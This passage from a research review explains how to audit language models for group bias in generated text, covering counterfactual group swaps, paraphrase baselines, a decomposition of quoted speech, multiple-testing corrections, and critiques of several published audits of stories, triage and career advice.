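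| | Experience, text about Jews | Agency, text about Jews | Experience, other text | Agency, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.004* | −0.002 | +0.01* | +0.01* |
| Jump in July 1941 | +0.32 | +0.47* | −0.20 | +0.45* |
| Change in trend afterwards | +0.009 | +0.01 | −0.02* | −0.02* |

Landry and colleagues conclude that propagandists gradually denied Jews the capacity to feel, and after the killing began credited them with more capacity to plan. The words "plans", "evil", "sadistic" and "hatred" became more common after July 1941, while "love" and "honor" became rarer. The researchers call this demonisation and suggest that it may have helped to justify the murders.

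The decline in experience words is the better supported of the two results. It totals about 0.65 percentage points over thirteen and a half years, while the same words became more common in the rest of the propaganda. Negative emotion words showed no trend in those years, so growing hostility alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

The rise in agency words is less convincing as a finding about Jews, because these words increased by almost the same amount in text about other subjects (0.45 against 0.47). Perhaps propagandists wrote more about all kinds of plans and decisions after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The two sets of text differ only in their later trends, and the upward trend in text about Jews was not quite statistically significant.

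It is also doubtful whether experience and agency moved differently. One trend was significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't mean they differed significantly from each other, and Landry and colleagues didn't test whether they did. Before July 1941 the trends were −0.004 and −0.002, each with a standard error of 0.002, so the difference between them is no larger than either trend's standard error. The difference between the two jumps is also well within the margin of error.

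The data are also sparse, covering 30 of the 164 months before July 1941 and 28 of the 46 after that. Some months have little more than 100 words, so one extra word could change the score by nearly a point. Nobody checked the single coder's selections, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The dictionary method also doesn't distinguish whose mental state a word describes, so it counts "hatred" whether the propagandist means the Jews' hatred or the Germans'. Landry and colleagues call the results suggestive, not conclusive.

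The case for separate scores holds even without these disputed trends. Both kinds of word were more common just after July 1941 than the earlier trend predicted, though only one increase was statistically significant. A combined score would have risen, which would have made it look as though propagandists had begun to treat Jews as more fully human just as the mass murder began.

The same thing could happen on a small scale in generated stories. Suppose tenants from one group feel cold, frightened and ashamed, and decide to leave. Tenants from another group feel angry, and decide to stop paying, ignore a letter and change the lock. Each group has four mental states per story, so a score that combines feelings and decisions would rate them equal. But readers are likely to pity the first group and blame the second.

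## How can changing the group in a prompt reveal an omission?

Counting can show that Portuguese tenants speak less than Scottish tenants in a thousand generated eviction reports, but not why. The prompts for the two groups may have called for different kinds of text. A group swap rules out this explanation because the auditor writes both prompts and changes only the group.

The design below combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately. It is not an established procedure, and most of its steps can go wrong.

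### An audit of Marsh Lane

1. Write about 40 prompts for scenes in which a member of the group could plausibly speak. One might ask for an 80-word news report about tenants who lose their flats after withholding rent over a broken boiler. The prompt shouldn't ask for quotations, because the model would then probably supply them for everyone.
2. Write each prompt once for Portuguese tenants and once for Scottish tenants, and leave every other word alone. Also write a baseline edit, which keeps the group and changes something harmless, such as "flats" to "apartments".
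3. Generate ten outputs from each version with the same settings.
4. Hide the group from the annotators where possible, by replacing names and labels with neutral ones. "Maria Silva" becomes "Tenant 1". A letter from Porto may still give her away. Masking also helps software that recognises some names better than others.
5. Record whether each output mentions a tenant, whether a tenant speaks and how many words the tenants' quotations contain. Score names, indirect quotations and mental states separately.
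6. Within each scene, subtract one group's average from the other's. Then average these differences over all the scenes.

The auditor should also record refusals, since a tenant can't speak in a story that the model declines to write. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, complain that many auditors discard refusals without saying so, although models may refuse requests about some groups more often than others.

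### Half the words with the same number of mentions

The scores from step 5 fit together in one equation:

*V* = *m* × *s* × *w*

*V* is the expected number of quoted words per text from members of the group. The share of texts that mention a member is *m*, the share of those texts in which a member speaks is *s*, and *w* is the mean number of quoted words when one does. Here is an invented result for two groups:

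| | *m* | *s* | *w* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 60 | 45.6 |
| Group B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 40 | 22.8 |

Group B gets half as many quoted words as group A, although the model mentions both groups equally often. Group B's members speak in three quarters as many texts (0.60 / 0.80), and when they speak, they get two thirds as many words (40 / 60). Multiplying the two fractions gives one half.

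Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so they can divide the gap between the two causes:

ln(45.6 / 22.8) = ln(0.80 / 0.60) + ln(60 / 40)

0.693 = 0.288 + 0.405

About 42% of the gap comes from speaking less often (0.288 / 0.693) and 58% from speaking more briefly. An auditor who recorded only whether tenants speak would miss more than half of the gap.

The division describes the gap without explaining it. The model may quote group B only in scenes where everybody speaks briefly, such as street interviews. Then *w* would be lower for group B even if the model would quote group A just as briefly in the same scenes. Comparing *w* only in scenes where both groups speak would help detect this. The auditor should also check text length, since tenants have less room to speak in shorter reports, and indirect quotations, since the model may paraphrase group B's words instead of quoting them.

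### Changes and directions

Step 6 keeps the sign of each difference, so a scene in which Portuguese tenants speak more can offset one in which they speak less. Many bias tests ignore the sign and check only whether the output changed. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, the CAFFE framework, which borrows the test case from software engineering. The tester writes down the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the prompts themselves, the model's settings and a threshold for fairness. A program then compares the meaning of the responses, and the model passes if its score reaches the threshold.

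Writing all this down in advance lets someone else repeat the test. Parziale and colleagues define a model as fair if its output stays the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. But sampled output often changes even when the prompt doesn't, so a difference between two outputs may not be due to the change of group. A similarity score also can't show which group lost its quotation.

The model described earlier quotes both groups equally often, but in 48% of pairs the tenant speaks in only one of the two outputs. This unsigned difference stays near 48% however many pairs the auditor collects. The signed difference averages zero because half of the disagreements favour each group. It will usually be within about seven percentage points of zero with 400 pairs, and within about 1.4 with 10,000.

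*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of difference. The researchers took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of genders (man or woman) for the narrator and the other person. Four models then judged who was at fault.

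Changing one person's gender altered between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. The net shift in favour of women was much smaller, at 1.7% to 5.2%. Qwen-32B had the highest figure on both measures. When Sharma and colleagues asked it for five verdicts on the same text, about 93% of the answers matched the majority. At that rate, two runs of one prompt could disagree up to about 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07), so random variation could account for much of the model's 19.1%. It can't easily account for the net shift, because random changes should favour men as often as women.

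Signed averages can hide real differences, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. If a model quoted Portuguese tenants less in news reports and more in short stories, the overall difference could be zero. The auditor should therefore report the difference for each kind of scene as well as the average.

### *Compared to What?*

Swapping the group also changes the prompt's wording, and any change in wording may affect a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a swap's apparent effect comes from rewording alone. They used 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should make no difference. For each question, they swapped the gendered words and, separately, paraphrased one sentence.

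In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 14.1%, a difference well within chance. Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.038), so the smaller model's result doesn't mean that gender never matters.

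The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of a text, a Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, the model changed 14%. They therefore matched the paraphrase to the swap by the number of words and pieces of words altered. In one patient's message, the swap changed "28F" to "28M", and the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense" one.

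MedPerturb, which introduced a set of 100 patient descriptions, had concluded that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. Yang and colleagues then used those descriptions to test two Llama models with four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colourful language. The models answered three questions about each patient, and the researchers measured the change in five ways, making 120 tests. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender.

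Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with the random variation between repeated answers to the original prompt. By this easier standard, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when they used paraphrases as the baseline. Repeating the prompt is not enough of a control because rewording changes models' answers beyond their random variation, and only a baseline edit measures that change.

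A test this strict might miss real effects, so they tried it on an obvious one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, far more than the paraphrases did. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers to the same question.

The test could still miss a weak effect, since one hundred descriptions are not many. A paraphrase also sometimes changes a text's meaning slightly, so a gender effect has to be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues warn that "no different from a paraphrase" doesn't mean "no effect".

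Their tests on MedPerturb were also unsigned, meaning that they ignored the direction of a change. Suppose that paraphrases change 10% of answers at random, and that gender swaps also change 10%, but always to women's disadvantage. An unsigned test would give the same result for both, though the second pattern is discriminatory.

### Professors and nurses

Yang and colleagues did find directional bias when they tested for it. They took 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, half about men and half about women, and changed the gender in each. Two Qwen models then had to say which profession the person had. The researchers calculated the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, of "professor". They fitted the equation

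Δ = *βd* + *e*

where Δ is the change in the log-odds, *d* is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for a swap from female to male, and *e* is random variation. Because half of the swaps go each way, any general effect of editing a biography cancels out of *β*.

The estimate of *β* was about −0.5 for both models, so changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. This effect was far larger than chance would explain. Yet the models seldom changed their answer, because most biographies made the profession obvious. In the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. An auditor who only counted changed answers would probably have dismissed the bias.

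For a similar reason, an audit of voice should count quoted words as well as record whether anyone speaks. If a model cuts a tenant's quotation from 60 words to 40, a yes-or-no measure shows no difference, because the tenant speaks in both texts. The most sensitive measures that Yang and colleagues used compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. These won't help with stories, which have no short list of possible answers.

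### When wording favours one group

Averaging signed differences removes random variation, but not an effect of wording that always pushes in the same direction. Yang and colleagues found such effects when they repeated a study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. The study compared eight groups of patients, defined by race and gender, which makes 28 pairs. Changing the group altered the average probability that the model refused treatment in 13 pairs, while paraphrasing altered it in all 28. After correction for the number of tests, these counts fell to 5 and 18. Adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" changed the average for every group.

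They point out that four of the five remaining differences between groups had a significant paraphrase effect alongside them, and take this as a reason to doubt that race was the cause. This argument is weaker than it looks because 18 of the 28 paraphrase effects were significant, so about three of any five differences would have one alongside by chance. It would be better to test directly whether the group had a larger effect than the paraphrase. Even so, the result shows that a few incidental words can produce a difference in averages.

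An auditor who changes the group in a prompt has to choose words for it. "Portuguese tenants", "tenants from Porto" and "Maria Silva and her neighbours" all indicate the same nationality, but they differ in length, formality and what else they suggest. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a treatment comes in several versions with different effects. They can define the treatment more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across versions, or estimate an average over versions. Yang and colleagues chose a form of averaging, but checking for stability seems better for an audit of voice. If Portuguese tenants get fewer quoted words with each of three or four wordings, the wording is an unlikely cause, while a gap that appears with only one wording is evidence about that phrase.

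### The same prompt twice

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) audited how five models judge the urgency of emergency patients on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They added invented first names to real hospital records. For 9,346 patients, they changed the gender and the first name and checked whether the model gave a different level.

Young and Matthews also ran every pair with the name, age and gender removed, which left two identical prompts because the clinical details were the same. Any remaining disagreement should therefore be random, even though they had set the models to choose the most likely text each time. In the table, the ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

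| Model | Pairs that disagree, gender and name changed | Pairs that disagree, both removed with age | Ratio, gender and name changed | Ratio, both removed with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |

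Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation, because each changed its answer in more than 5% of pairs. The table supports this for Gemini and probably for GPT-4.1 Nano. But DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers at least about as often when gender was hidden and the two prompts were identical. Young and Matthews treat these results as failures to reduce bias by hiding gender. A simpler explanation is that gender did not cause most of the disagreement. The comparison is not exact, because random variation might differ when a prompt includes the patient's details. Young and Matthews did deliberately run identical prompts as a control, but only on Gemini, which turned out to be the steadiest of the five models, with different answers in two of 499 pairs.

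DeepSeek's ratio tells a different story from its rate of disagreement. When the prompts showed gender, women got the less urgent level more than twice as often as men did, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.90 to 2.44. When the prompts were identical, the ratio was 1.00, as it should be if the disagreements are random. The signed difference is a bias against women in about 4.4% of pairs, and the unsigned one would have hidden it completely. (Gemini's 1.22 with identical prompts means little, because it comes from fewer than 50 disagreements.)

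GPT-4.1 Nano's overall ratio was close to even, but it was 0.80 for patients under 45 and 1.68 for those aged 65 and over. These opposite differences may have cancelled out in the overall ratio.

### Names or labels

An auditor can signal a group with an explicit label, such as "Portuguese", or with names that suggest it. Labels are clear, but they can sound odd. Few people would ask for a story about "Scottish tenants" in Dundee, so that prompt may get an unusual response. An auditor can check for this by adding a third version that just says "tenants", which shows whether the model quotes Portuguese tenants less than unlabelled ones or quotes Scottish tenants more.

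Names are more natural but less precise. A name can suggest age, class and religion as well as nationality, and the model may not connect it with the intended group. The auditor should use many names for each group, so that one unusual name doesn't decide the result.

Young and Matthews tested labels and names separately. With DeepSeek, changing only the label and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, compared with 2.15 when the first name changed as well. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race gave 1.02, so new names did not by themselves shift the answers in either direction. Much of the bias appears to have come from the label, and a matching name appears to have strengthened it.

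Changing only the gender label altered 19.2% of Gemini's answers, but changing the label and the name together altered only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name makes the model's judgement more stable. However, they ran Gemini's extra tests through a different online service from the main ones, and all three extra conditions altered between 18% and 20% of answers. If they compared these answers with originals from the first service, the change of service may have caused the higher rates. An auditor should run both prompts in each pair through the same service, with the same version of the model and on the same day if possible.

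### Swaps that change the scene

Some swaps turn a plausible scene into an implausible one. Young and Matthews left out 22 patients with pregnancy-related, prostate and similar complaints because changing their gender would make no clinical sense. In an audit of who speaks, a story about an asylum hearing is plausible for a Syrian family but not for a Scottish one. The model might turn the Scottish version into satire or spend several sentences explaining how the family got there, and either would change the amount of speech for reasons unrelated to how the model treats Scots. The auditor should remove such scenes before looking at any outputs, to avoid the temptation to remove scenes because their results are inconvenient.

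Other swaps leave the scene plausible but change more than the group. When Sharma and colleagues changed one partner's gender in a romantic conflict, they also turned a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple, or the reverse. They reran their analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance. Models still blamed the narrator more when the other person was a woman, but the effect was smaller. With Llama 70B, the odds of blame were about 4 times as high, compared with 8 times in the full set. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from the type of couple, or from something else about romantic conflicts.

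This problem is harder with nationality. If Marsh Lane is in Britain, Portuguese tenants are probably immigrants and Scottish tenants are not. A model might give Portuguese tenants shorter quotations because it portrays them as speaking little English. The auditor could remove the difference in migration by stating in the prompt that all the tenants grew up on the street. But many people would consider the assumption about English part of the bias, and an auditor who removed it would underestimate that bias. The auditor should report which differences the prompts held constant and which they left for the model to fill in.

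The other characters in a scene belong to groups too. Sharma and colleagues changed each person's gender separately and found that, in all four models, the gender of the person the model was not judging had the larger effect. Similarly, how much a tenant speaks could depend on whether the housing officer is Portuguese or Scottish. An auditor can check this by testing all four combinations of the tenant's and officer's nationalities.

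Before testing, the auditor should also check that each prompt conveys the intended group. When Sharma and colleagues checked 50 of their rewritten posts, the other person's gender was correct in all of them and the storyteller's in 92%. Such errors make a real difference look smaller. Here they are too few to explain why the storyteller's gender mattered so much less, but they might explain a smaller gap.

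The kind of text matters as much as the wording. Vladimirova and colleagues tested how often a small Qwen model used stereotypical words about Christian and Muslim men and women. The rate was above 5% for all four groups in story continuations, but for none of them in personnel memos. An auditor who used only one kind of text could therefore report a problem with every group or with none. Neither result would show that the model treats the groups differently, since that depends on the gaps between their rates. If memos rarely quote anybody, an audit based on them would also be unlikely to find a difference in which groups are quoted.

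### How many prompts, and how many tests?

Ten outputs from the same prompt resemble each other, so they are worth less than ten outputs from different prompts. Suppose the auditor uses *n* prompts and generates *k* outputs from each version. The number of quoted words varies between outputs from one prompt with standard deviation *σ*, and the true difference between the groups varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation *τ*. The standard error of the average difference is then

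SE = √(*τ*² / *n* + 2*σ*² / *nk*)

More outputs per prompt reduce only the second term. With *σ* = 30 words and *τ* = 15 words, the results look like this:

| Prompts | Outputs per version | Total outputs | Standard error, in quoted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 800 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 800 | 2.4 |

An audit with 200 prompts and 800 outputs gives a slightly more precise answer than one with 40 prompts and 8,000 outputs. But writing 200 good prompts is much more work, and with only two outputs per version, the auditor learns little about any single scene.

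The analysis has to account for the pairs being grouped by prompt. An auditor who treated the 400 pairs in the first row as unrelated would get a standard error of about 2.3 instead of 3.2 and would report too many differences as real. The simplest solution is to calculate one difference per prompt and analyse those 40 numbers. Sharma and colleagues used a regression that gives each post its own baseline, because some conflicts attract blame whoever is involved. Neither solution helps if the auditor uses only one label for each group, because any effect of that label is present in every prompt.

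An audit of five groups allows ten pairwise comparisons. Counting six features makes 60 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if the model treated everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result would need a *p*-value below 0.0008. Young and Matthews used it when they compared models. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Sharma and colleagues used, is less strict. The auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *r* whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *r* / 60, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%. The auditor can also avoid much of the problem by naming one main outcome in advance, such as the difference in *V* between two groups.

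*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without these controls. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice with 30 prompts, each beginning with one of eight identities, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused any request, but the researchers report that GPT-4 hedged more, using words such as "might" and "perhaps", when advising younger men than when advising older women born in the United States.

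Amiri-Margavi and colleagues generated one answer for each prompt and identity, used one wording for each identity and had no baseline edits, so they can't separate the effect of identity from random variation or from a reaction to the wording. Eight identities make 28 pairs, which means 224 tests across four measures and two models. About 11 would be significant by chance at the 5% level, and the researchers did not correct for this. The smallest *p*-value they give for hedging is 0.012, but a Bonferroni correction for the 28 pairs alone would require one below 0.0018.

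The difference is also small in absolute terms. The published averages appear to be counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used about 12 hedging words across 30 answers to the older women and 22 across 30 answers to younger men born in the United States. A few cautious answers could produce that gap. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call their results exploratory and ask for replication. A follow-up could test only this comparison, with new prompts, several ways of describing each person and repeated answers to every prompt.

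## What have audits of generated stories and news found?

No published audit seems to have counted quotations, dialogue or mental states by group in text that language models compose from scratch. One may exist, since researchers publish new audits of generated stories almost every month. Most available audits measure the words around a character, the character's topics or role in the plot, or whether the group appears at all. Many of them estimate *m* in the equation *V* = *m* × *s* × *w*, which is the share of texts that mention a member of the group. None estimates *s* or *w*, which describe how often and how fully the group's members speak.

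### Conversations between men and women

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) comes closest to an audit of speech. The researchers asked models for two lines of dialogue between two people, each either a woman or a man. They sorted the dialogues by topic and by who was speaking to whom, then compared how often each topic came up in each pairing. GPT-4's dialogues fell into seven topics, including careers, appearance and housework. This method could show that a model has women discuss housework more often than men do, but not that women speak less, because the prompt specifies who takes part in the conversation.

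*You Talkin to Me?* (2026) counts who speaks to whom in film screenplays, a count that is missing for generated text. When men and women talk to each other, they address each other about equally often. But most same-gender lines are between men, so men still have more of the dialogue. An audit of generated stories that looked only at mixed-gender conversations could miss a large gap.

One attempt to reduce bias suggests that a character could gain power while losing speech. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) presents word clouds of the terms that described main characters in stories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Asian and Pacific Islander characters, the frequent words at first included speech verbs such as "explained" and "discussed". After mitigation, they included "implemented", "optimized" and "led". These characters would probably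 score higher on agency, but they may also talk less. The word clouds are the only evidence for this, and a word can shrink in a word cloud without becoming rare in the stories.

### Feelings for women, plans for men

*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a small qualitative study, comes closest to examining interiority. McKenna and Tshuma asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete two story openings. In one, a named person gets out of bed. In the other, the person collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. They used 12 names, including their own, that suggested different races and genders. They collected 96 stories, along with 16 answers to questions about economic development.

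McKenna and Tshuma conclude that women in these stories have rich inner lives while men make plans. In one of Grok's stories, Nompilo Tshuma feels a familiar weight in her chest and is thinking about a message from a former lover. Grok gives Schalk, whose name suggests an Afrikaner man, a bursary to study engineering and a plan for the coming year. In the terms of mind perception, Grok gives her experience and him agency. McKenna and Tshuma also found that stories about Black characters focused on hardship and family sacrifice, while white characters moved easily into universities and careers.

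They also noticed that fathers in nearly all the stories are stoic and nod quietly, while mothers cry, hug people and state the story's message. If this reading is right, a count would find more quotations from mothers than from fathers. In the stories about Black men, the father is often dead or gone before the story begins, so he can't speak at all.

The contrast between Nompilo and Schalk may be partly due to the prompts. Her story seems to continue the opening about getting out of bed, while his seems to continue the one about the certificate. A character who has just passed his final exams has more reason to make plans than one who has just woken up. The study also has only one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, and McKenna and Tshuma report examples instead of counts. They call their findings suggestive.

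In a test with McKenna's own name, ChatGPT first put the character "Sioux McKenna" in a New York apartment, preoccupied by a dream about a mysterious man. When McKenna logged in as herself and repeated the prompt, the character became a researcher in Makhanda, the South African town where McKenna works. An auditor should therefore use an account with no personal history.

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024), a larger and older comparison, found a similar difference between women and men. It compared stories by GPT-3.5 with stories that people on Reddit had written from the same prompts. In the GPT-3.5 stories, female protagonists scored lower than male ones on dominance, and the words associated with them had more to do with appearance and less with intellect. The human stories showed the same pattern, so the model may have been reproducing a habit of human writers.

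### Queer personas and their topics

A group can speak at length but only on a few subjects. Van Dijk saw this in newspapers that quoted minority speakers mostly on religion and culture. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) tested for something similar in text generated by four models that anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-35B. The prompts covered five settings, including a tenant talking to a landlord, a patient to a doctor and an employee to a supervisor. In another, the model played a person chatting with a friend.

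Each prompt gave one person an identity. Some identities were queer ("gay man"), some were explicitly not queer ("cis man", where "cis" means not transgender), and some had no label ("man"). The "cis" version serves as a control because it adds an unusual label without making the person queer. Ghosal and colleagues collected 100 responses to each prompt, which gave them 18,600 texts for each model in each setting and 372,000 in total. They removed the identity words before analysing the texts.

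A program sorted the responses into topics. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each topic for two groups, the researchers' measure of topic divergence is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q* / *M*)

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q* and the sums run over all topics. The result is 0 when both groups have the same mix of topics. Suppose that tenants from group A talk about repairs in 95% of their conversations and about their identity in 5%, and that the figures for group B are 70% and 30%. With logarithms to base 2, which give a maximum of 1, the divergence is about 0.085.

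The topics for queer people differed significantly from those for both other groups in all four models and all five settings. In some settings, such as Gemma's conversations with landlords, they were about as far from the "cis" topics as from the unlabelled ones, so an unusual label is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A simple classifier using only vocabulary also identified texts about queer people more reliably than the others in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. Human readers found them easier to identify too.

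Ghosal and colleagues then read the most distinctive words and topics. Conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health or gender transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of complaints. Queer employees talked more about discrimination. In one example, a friend asks about holiday plans. Gemma's cis man describes a small gathering with ageing parents, while its gay man complains about an aunt who asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Ghosal and colleagues see nothing wrong with either answer alone and object only to the repetition. Both characters speak in the first person, so counting first-person speech would not detect this difference.

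The divergence score is weaker evidence for the study's larger claim, that the topics are narrow. It measures how different two groups' topics are, but not which group has fewer. In the invented example, group B actually has the more even mix. With so many texts, even a small divergence can be statistically significant, and Ghosal and colleagues warn that scores from different settings or models can't be compared. Recommendation letters were much alike for all three groups, so the problem also depends on what the user asks for.

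### Present, but always the one helped

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that did not mention race or gender, leaving the choice of group to the model. Between August and November 2023, the researchers collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts covered 50 scenarios about school, work and personal relationships, each in two versions. For example, in the neutral version of one scenario, an American student excels in science class, and in the other version, an American star student mentors a struggling one. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times.

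To estimate the characters' race, Shieh and colleagues mostly used Florida voter records, in which 27 million people had stated their own. "Maria" counts as 72.3% Latina, for example, because that was the share among voters with the name. The researchers measured omission in the neutral stories with a representation ratio:

*R*(rep) = share of characters from a group / the group's share of the US population

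White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and subject, and their median ratio was between 1.25 and 1.34. Every minority was under-represented. The lowest median ratio was 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African names in stories about work.

For stories with a helper and somebody who needs help, Shieh and colleagues calculated a subordination ratio:

*R*(sub) = group's share of the people helped / group's share of the helpers

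A value above 1 means the group appears more often among those who need help. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the stories about school. The first column covers 75,000 neutral stories, and the other two cover 75,000 more in which one student mentors another.

| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
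| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of the mentoring stories, although she appeared in less than 1% of the neutral ones. She was the struggling student 37 times as often as she was the star student. An auditor who counted only mentions in the mentoring stories might have concluded that the models represented Latina students well. Amari, a name mostly given to Black Americans, is an exception to this pattern, but only PaLM 2 made her a star student.

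Some of the published ratios are very large, such as Claude 2.0's figure of 1,308.6 for Latino boys at school. A ratio that high is possible only when the group almost never appears among the helpers, so a few more Latino boys as star students could reduce it sharply. The direction of the ratios is better evidence than their size. Shieh and colleagues made 120 comparisons for Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters, separated by gender, model and subject. These characters were subordinate in 104 of the comparisons, while White characters were subordinate in one of 30.

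A greater weakness is that the published examples of these prompts use the word "American" only for the helper. A model asked for an American star student who mentors a struggling student could easily make the second student foreign for contrast. Several of the stories fit this explanation, since Maria has just moved from Mexico and Ahmed comes from Cairo. It doesn't explain Jamal, and naming the American students mainly John and Sarah is itself a bias. But only another set of prompts, in which both students are described as American or neither is, could show how much of the subordination comes from the word "American".

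Shieh and colleagues didn't count speech. Of the four stories they print about Maria, Ahmed, Priya and Jamal, only Jamal's contains a direct quotation. He has lost his job, and a social worker called Sara arranges food for his family and stops the power company from cutting them off. Jamal speaks 13 words, all to thank her, and Sara replies with five. He has more than twice as many quoted words as she does, although she makes every important decision.

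### Older characters and their helpers

The models in *Laissez-Faire Harms* are long out of date. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about age in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*. They also report that work on nationality, by a team including two of the *Laissez-Faire Harms* researchers, found similar patterns of omission and subordination. Newer models may well still show these patterns, but this doesn't show that Maria's numbers would be the same today.

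Sojib and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B for 500-word stories on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking, making friends and current politics. Each prompt requested a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or a person. They ran each prompt three times on each model, which produced 594 stories. They then used Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the main character's age and record who solved the central problem and who helped.

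When the prompt just said "a person", the median age of the main character was 30. Only 6% of these characters were between 40 and 59, and 15 of the 198 were 60 or older, all of them in Gemini's stories. The models' portrayals of older adults also seem to have varied little. The median age was 72, and Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

A younger person helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while someone of a similar age did in only 8%. This is partly expected, because most people a 72-year-old meets are younger. But friends of the same age are common, so 8% seems low.

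Older protagonists solved the central problem themselves in 46% of their stories, and younger ones in 57%. Sojib and colleagues found no significant difference after accounting for the similarity between stories from the same prompt, though the gap would be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.03) if all the stories were independent. Their sample is too small to rule out a real gap of that size.

The strongest evidence about voice comes from a qualitative reading of some of the stories. Characters who help an older person sometimes make decisions for them. In one of Gemini's stories, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him it is for his safety. In another, a refrigerator says it has locked a drawer to protect its owner. One of GPT-5's older characters feels like a guest in her own life, so readers at least get her view of the arrangement. Nobody counted how often the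 older characters object or how often others listen to them.

The prompts are also ambiguous. A story "for an older adult" could be about an older adult or meant for an older reader, as Sojib and colleagues acknowledge. A model that took the second meaning might have written something closer to friendly advice about online banking, which would almost have to include a helper who explains things.

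Some of what looks like a stereotype about one group may also be a general pattern in generated fiction. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compares characters in stories written by people and by eight models. The models' characters were more likely to be stock types who change during the story, often in a way that conveys a moral. One of Gemini's older characters, who overcomes a resistance to anything new and learns photography, could therefore be typical of these models' characters of any age, which is why the comparison with younger protagonists matters.

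### Missing foxes and extra women

Audits that count who appears in a text measure voice less directly, but they have produced some of the clearest numbers. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) examined generated stories about animals. According to ScienceAlert, they collected 23,800 responses, of which 9,673 (41%) had male animal characters and 513 (2%) had female ones. In the remaining 57%, the models avoided giving the animal a gender. That is almost 19 males for each female, compared with about two in an analysis of 300 popular children's books.

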